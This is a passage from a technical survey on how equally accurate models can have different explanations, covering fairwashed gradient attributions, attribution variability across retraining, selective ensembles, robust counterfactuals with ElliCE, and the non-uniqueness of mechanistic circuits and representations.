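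*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a lender that discriminates by sex. Its score is 0.9 × sex + 0.1 × income, with sex coded as 1 for men and −1 for women, and the large weight on sex is visible in the gradient. The lender then adds a third variable, taxes, which is always 0.4 × income, and adds 1000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score. The extra term is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes. But the weights are now 0.9 for sex, 400.1 for income and −1000 for taxes, so sex looks irrelevant.

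Their general theorem covers curved data manifolds. Suppose the manifold has d dimensions, the input has D features, and the gradients are scaled so that no entry exceeds 0.5. Then for any classifier and any target explanation, there is another classifier that agrees with the first on the whole manifold and whose gradient matches the target with a mean squared error of at most d/D. The proof keeps the first classifier's gradient along the manifold and replaces it with the target in the other D − d directions.

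With 30 dimensions and 3,000 pixels, the bound is 0.01. A map that gives 1% of the pixels a score of 0.5 and the rest zero differs from a blank map by only 0.0025, so the theorem doesn't guarantee control over an explanation that highlights a few pixels. For neural networks, Anders and colleagues instead train the second classifier to match both the first one's outputs and the target explanation, and they report that both matches hold on test data.

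The proposed remedy is to project the gradient onto the directions that run along the data manifold. In the lending example, one direction changes sex, and the other changes income together with the corresponding taxes. The projected gradient is (0.9, 0.086, 0.034) for both the honest and the disguised model. With real images, the analyst has to estimate these directions from data, and a poor estimate leaves part of the manipulation in the projected gradient.

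The table shows how the two arguments apply to common attribution methods. Integrated gradients add up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the input. Occlusion covers part of the input and records the change in the prediction.

| Attribution | Same after a logit shift? | Same for models that agree on the data manifold? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient of one logit | No | No |
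| Gradient of a probability or a logit difference | Yes | No |
| The same gradient, projected onto the manifold | Yes | Yes |
| Integrated gradients of a probability | Yes | No, even if the whole line stays on the manifold |
| Occlusion, measured by the change in probability | Yes | Only if the covered inputs are realistic |
| Change in probability when other realistic values replace a feature | Yes | Yes |

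Even methods that pass both tests can give different results across a Rashomon set, because its members only need a similar average loss on a finite sample. They can give different predictions for individual cases and for realistic inputs missing from the data. A penalty on large weights, however, would exclude the disguised lender, whose squared weights sum to more than a million.

### How much attributions differ in practice

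Apicella and colleagues retrained networks in the ordinary way, without trying to make them disagree. For each pair of networks, they measured the overlap between the top 5%, 10%, 20% or 25% of features, as ranked by plain gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and LRP. Networks with different starting weights had low overlap, and the trends were consistent across all four methods, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of any one method. On images, the overlap hardly changed as the accuracy tolerance rose from 0.1 to 3 percentage points, so a stricter accuracy requirement would not have made these explanations agree.

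Low overlap between two models' top-ranked features can exaggerate how differently the models behave. In the earlier two-predictor example, the best model has coefficients of 1.2 and 0.8, and a model with coefficients of 0.9 and 1.1 has an excess loss of only 0.009. The two models rank different predictors first, so the overlap of their top feature is zero, but their predictions typically differ by only 5% of the predictions' spread.

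Poiret and colleagues found that explanations converge as samples grow, though they compared classical models rather than networks. They averaged the SHAP values of the three best models at the largest sample size to form a "consensus", then measured how closely each model's explanation matched it at each sample size. The correlations in the table are rank correlations between sample size and that similarity.

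| Data set | Cases | Test accuracy of the three models | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS | 18,876 | 85.1–85.3% | 0.77 |
| Framingham (heart disease) | 4,240 | 80.8–83.3% | 0.88 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 73.9–75.9% | 0.86 |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 50.0–65.0% | 0.33 (not significant) |
| Student | 100 | 96.0–100% | −0.10 (not significant) |

Some of the increase is built in, because each model's explanation at the full sample size is part of the consensus. The German Credit models also differ by 15 percentage points in accuracy, so they would not belong to the same Rashomon set at any ordinary tolerance. On this data set, models given very few cases predicted badly but their explanations agreed well, so agreement between explanations is not evidence that the models have learned anything. As the number of cases grew, the agreement fell and then rose again.

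Apicella and colleagues cite two other studies that found similar variation. In a 2022 study by Watson and others, explanations from SHAP and integrated gradients changed with the starting weights and the order of the training examples. A 2024 study by Bogaert and others found substantially different explanations from language models with similar performance.

### Averaging and abstaining

One reply is that nobody has to rely on a single model. If an analyst averages the attributions of 20 independently trained networks, the average varies randomly only about 22% as much as the attributions of a single network. For gradients, the average is also an exact explanation of the model that averages the 20 networks' outputs. But a lender who uses this explanation has to train and run all 20 networks, because it doesn't explain any one of them.

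Averaging can also hide disagreement between networks. If a feature raises the score in half the networks and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, its average attribution is zero, the same as for a feature no network uses. Apicella and colleagues recommend reporting the standard deviation across models, or how often each feature is among the most important. Poiret and colleagues found that combining the three models made explanations more stable at large sample sizes on three of the five data sets, but not always at small sample sizes.

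The other option is to give no answer when the models disagree. Emily Black and colleagues proposed selective ensembles, which take a vote among separately trained models and abstain unless a statistical test finds a clear majority. With 20 models, two possible labels and a 5% significance level, at least 15 models have to agree. If 60% of the networks that training could produce would approve a loan applicant, an ensemble of 20 would approve the applicant about 13% of the time, reject them 0.2% of the time and abstain otherwise. Two lenders using this method would rarely give the applicant opposite answers, but both would usually abstain.

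Abstaining is less practical when many cases are like this. Apicella and colleagues found that on several data sets a small group of cases caused most of the disagreement about labels, so an abstaining system could still answer most cases. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, the disagreement was spread across more cases. Both remedies also rely on a sampled set of models, and near-optimal models outside it may still disagree.

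### Counterfactuals that hold across an ellipsoid

If a lender turns down a loan applicant and tells them to earn more, that advice should still work after the lender retrains its model. ElliCE, the method of Turbal and colleagues, looks for the smallest change to the input that would lead to approval under every model in an ellipsoid around the trained one.

For a linear score θᵀx with an approval threshold t, the ellipsoid contains every θ for which ½(θ − θ̂)ᵀH(θ − θ̂) ≤ ε, where θ̂ is the trained model and H is the Hessian. The least favourable model in it gives x a score of

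θ̂ᵀx − √(2ε xᵀH⁻¹x).

This follows from the inequality that gave the range of a linear claim about coefficients. The counterfactual is valid throughout the ellipsoid exactly when this worst score is at least t. One can apply the same check to a counterfactual from any other method, or solve for its critical tolerance:

ε* = (θ̂ᵀx − t)² / (2xᵀH⁻¹x).

In the earlier two-predictor example, with a tolerance of 0.05, suppose an applicant at (0, 0) needs a score of at least 1. The nearest point that reaches this score under the best model is (0.58, 0.38), but the least favourable near-optimal model gives that point only 0.83. The nearest point that reaches it under every near-optimal model is (0.58, 0.54), 15% further away. Getting there requires raising the two predictors by similar amounts, because the data determine their joint effect well.

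Advice to change one predictor is much more fragile. Raising predictor 1 by 0.83 is enough under the best model, but an increase of 2.07 is needed to work under every near-optimal model. For predictor 2, the required increases are 1.25 and 11.9. At tolerances of 0.062 or more, no increase in predictor 2 alone is guaranteed to work, because its coefficient is zero or negative in at least one near-optimal model.

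For a neural network, ElliCE freezes everything except the last layer and applies the formula to the outputs of the last hidden layer. If the last layer's Hessian is singular, ElliCE adds α times the identity matrix to make it invertible. In a direction where the true curvature is zero, the worst score then falls by √(2ε/α) for each unit that the hidden-layer output extends in that direction. With ε at 0.01, this drop is 4.5 if α is 0.001 and 0.45 if α is 0.1. A larger α therefore produces advice that is easier to follow but has a weaker guarantee.

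The problem is smaller in one of ElliCE's two modes, which picks the counterfactual from the training cases. A direction in the last layer's weights is exactly flat only if no training case's hidden-layer output has a component along it, so moving the weights in that direction cannot change a training case's score. The other mode searches all possible inputs by gradient descent and can return one whose score does change.

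Turbal and colleagues tested the counterfactuals on near-optimal networks produced by retraining, dropout and adversarial weight perturbation, with a tolerance of 10% of the training loss. The table shows the share of counterfactuals that every network in each test group accepted. The last column gives the average distance from the original case, in standardised units, when the researchers tuned each method for the adversarial group.

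| Data set and method | Retrained | Dropout | Adversarial | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FICO, ElliCE | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5.06 |
| FICO, Delta-robustness | 100% | 100% | 96% | 5.70 |
| FICO, T:Rex | 83% | 1% | 0% | 2.77 |
| Diabetes, ElliCE | 98% | 99% | 98% | 3.22 |
| Diabetes, T:Rex | 94% | 90% | 94% | 4.18 |
| Diabetes, ROAR | 86% | 40% | 31% | 1.86 |
| Diabetes, PROPLACE | 48% | 19% | 8% | 2.01 |

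The FICO rows use training cases as counterfactuals, and the Diabetes rows use the free search. Some of the less robust methods suggest much smaller changes, so part of ElliCE's advantage comes from suggesting larger ones. On German Credit, the other methods also reached at least 97%. ElliCE was faster throughout, taking 1.8 seconds on FICO compared with 7 for T:Rex and 242 for Delta-robustness.

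These are good results, but they don't test the guarantee directly. The researchers tuned ElliCE's ε on validation data to make its counterfactuals robust, so it didn't have to equal the tolerance of the test networks. They advise setting it slightly above that tolerance when it is known. The guarantee also covers only changes to the last layer, within an approximate ellipsoid. The test networks differ in earlier layers too, so the counterfactuals' robustness on them is an experimental finding that the theorem doesn't imply.

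A robust counterfactual can still include changes that a person cannot make. For one refused applicant in the German Credit data, the closest robust counterfactual involved ageing from 44 to 54. With age and other unchangeable features held constant, ElliCE generated a counterfactual that reduced the loan from 10,127 to 7,073 marks, shortened its term from 48 months to about 35, and added a registered telephone.

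### Several explanations of one network

Attributions and counterfactuals describe how a model's outputs depend on its inputs, while mechanistic explanations describe the computation in between. Mechanistic explanations raise two separate questions. The first is whether a single network has only one correct explanation, which would matter even if the Rashomon set contained only one model. The second is whether equally good networks share the same explanation.

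Researchers often explain a network by finding a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour on some task, and then describing what the circuit computes. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues showed with small networks that several circuits can reproduce the same behaviour, one circuit can have several interpretations, and several algorithms can match a single network's internal states.

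Redundancy is one reason different circuits can pass the same test. If two identical hidden units each add 1 to the score for "yes", and the network answers "yes" when that score exceeds 0.5, then either unit alone reproduces the decision. Each unit therefore passes the test as a circuit on its own, although the full network uses both.

Even a fixed circuit can have more than one interpretation. Suppose a network computes XOR of two inputs a and b, each 0 or 1, with hidden units h₁ = ReLU(a + b) and h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1) and output h₁ − 2h₂. One interpretation is that h₁ counts the ones and the network subtracts 2 if there are two of them. Another is that h₁ stands for "a or b", h₂ stands for "a and b", and the network outputs 1 when the first is true and the second is false. Both interpretations give the right output for all four inputs.

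An intervention can distinguish the two descriptions. If we force h₁ to 2 while h₂ is 0, the count description correctly predicts an output of 2, whereas the "or" description predicts 1 (true). But if the user treats any output above 0.5 as "true", both predictions are right again. The combination h₁ = 2, h₂ = 0 never occurs naturally, so the choice between the descriptions depends on behaviour outside the data, as it did for gradients.

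Either description is enough to predict which inputs will give an output above 0.5 after h₂ is deleted, but a claim that the network represents "or" needs evidence that rules out the count.

### One function, many representations

The second question has a clear answer in deep linear networks, which Braun and colleagues analysed in 2025. A two-layer linear network computes W₂W₁x, with hidden activity W₁x. For any invertible matrix G, replacing W₁ with GW₁ and W₂ with W₂G⁻¹ leaves the function unchanged but multiplies the hidden activity by G.

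Suppose the network copies its two inputs, and both weight matrices are the identity. The inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) then produce perpendicular hidden patterns, with a cosine similarity of 0. If G multiplies the first hidden unit by 10, the patterns become (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their similarity rises to 0.98. Comparing these patterns would suggest that one network represents the two inputs as unrelated and the other as nearly identical, although both networks copy every input perfectly. Conversely, two networks with the same W₁ but different W₂ have the same hidden activity but compute different functions. Huang and colleagues cite work from 2026 that extends this separation between hidden activity and function to nonlinear networks.

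Braun and colleagues also found that networks have to use representations suited to the task if their outputs are to withstand small random changes to their weights. In the copying example, the same small noise in every weight causes about 25 times as much squared error in the stretched network as in the original. The stretched network's squared weights add up to 102, compared with 4 for the original, so a penalty on large weights would favour the original. With such a penalty, the best networks can differ only by rotations and reflections of the hidden activity, which preserve all similarities between patterns.

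The answer therefore depends on how the Rashomon set is defined. A set based on prediction loss alone includes both networks even at a tolerance of zero, while one based on penalised loss excludes the stretched network unless the tolerance is at least as large as the difference in penalty.

### Does training make networks converge?

There is substantial evidence that trained networks have a lot in common internally. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that representations in different networks become more alike as the networks get larger and their tasks more complex. One reason they give is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. A 2025 study led by Ann Huang found that separately trained recurrent networks had more similar dynamics when the task was harder.

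These results come from trained networks, and training favours some near-optimal solutions over others. Huang and colleagues cite several studies that found a preference for solutions with small weights and low rank, and a preference of this kind removes the freedom in the linear example. Training could therefore lead to similar representations even if the Rashomon set contains very different ones.

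Using steered walks, Huang and colleagues found recurrent networks with the same outputs but much more varied dynamics than retraining produced. Their altered vision transformer suggests that internal representations can also vary in ImageNet classification, a harder task, though its low similarity score is difficult to interpret. Convergence among trained networks therefore does not show that the task requires the shared representation.

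The argument that fewer representations can serve many tasks could still hold for the whole set. Testing it would require steering networks trained on increasingly difficult tasks, giving each the same freedom to move, and checking whether the most different mechanism each can reach becomes more similar to its original as difficulty increases. The finding that harder tasks leave a smaller share of flat directions is consistent with the argument, but a smaller share of millions of directions can still allow very different mechanisms.

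An analyst can test a mechanistic claim in both ways. Retraining from new starting weights shows whether the mechanism is typical of what training produces. Moving the network's weights while holding its outputs fixed, with or without steering away from the mechanism, can show that good performance doesn't require it. The claim that a network stores its memories at fixed points failed the second test. All the originally trained networks used fixed points, but these disappeared as the weights moved, even without steering. The next network trained in the same way will probably use fixed points too, but the task doesn't require them.
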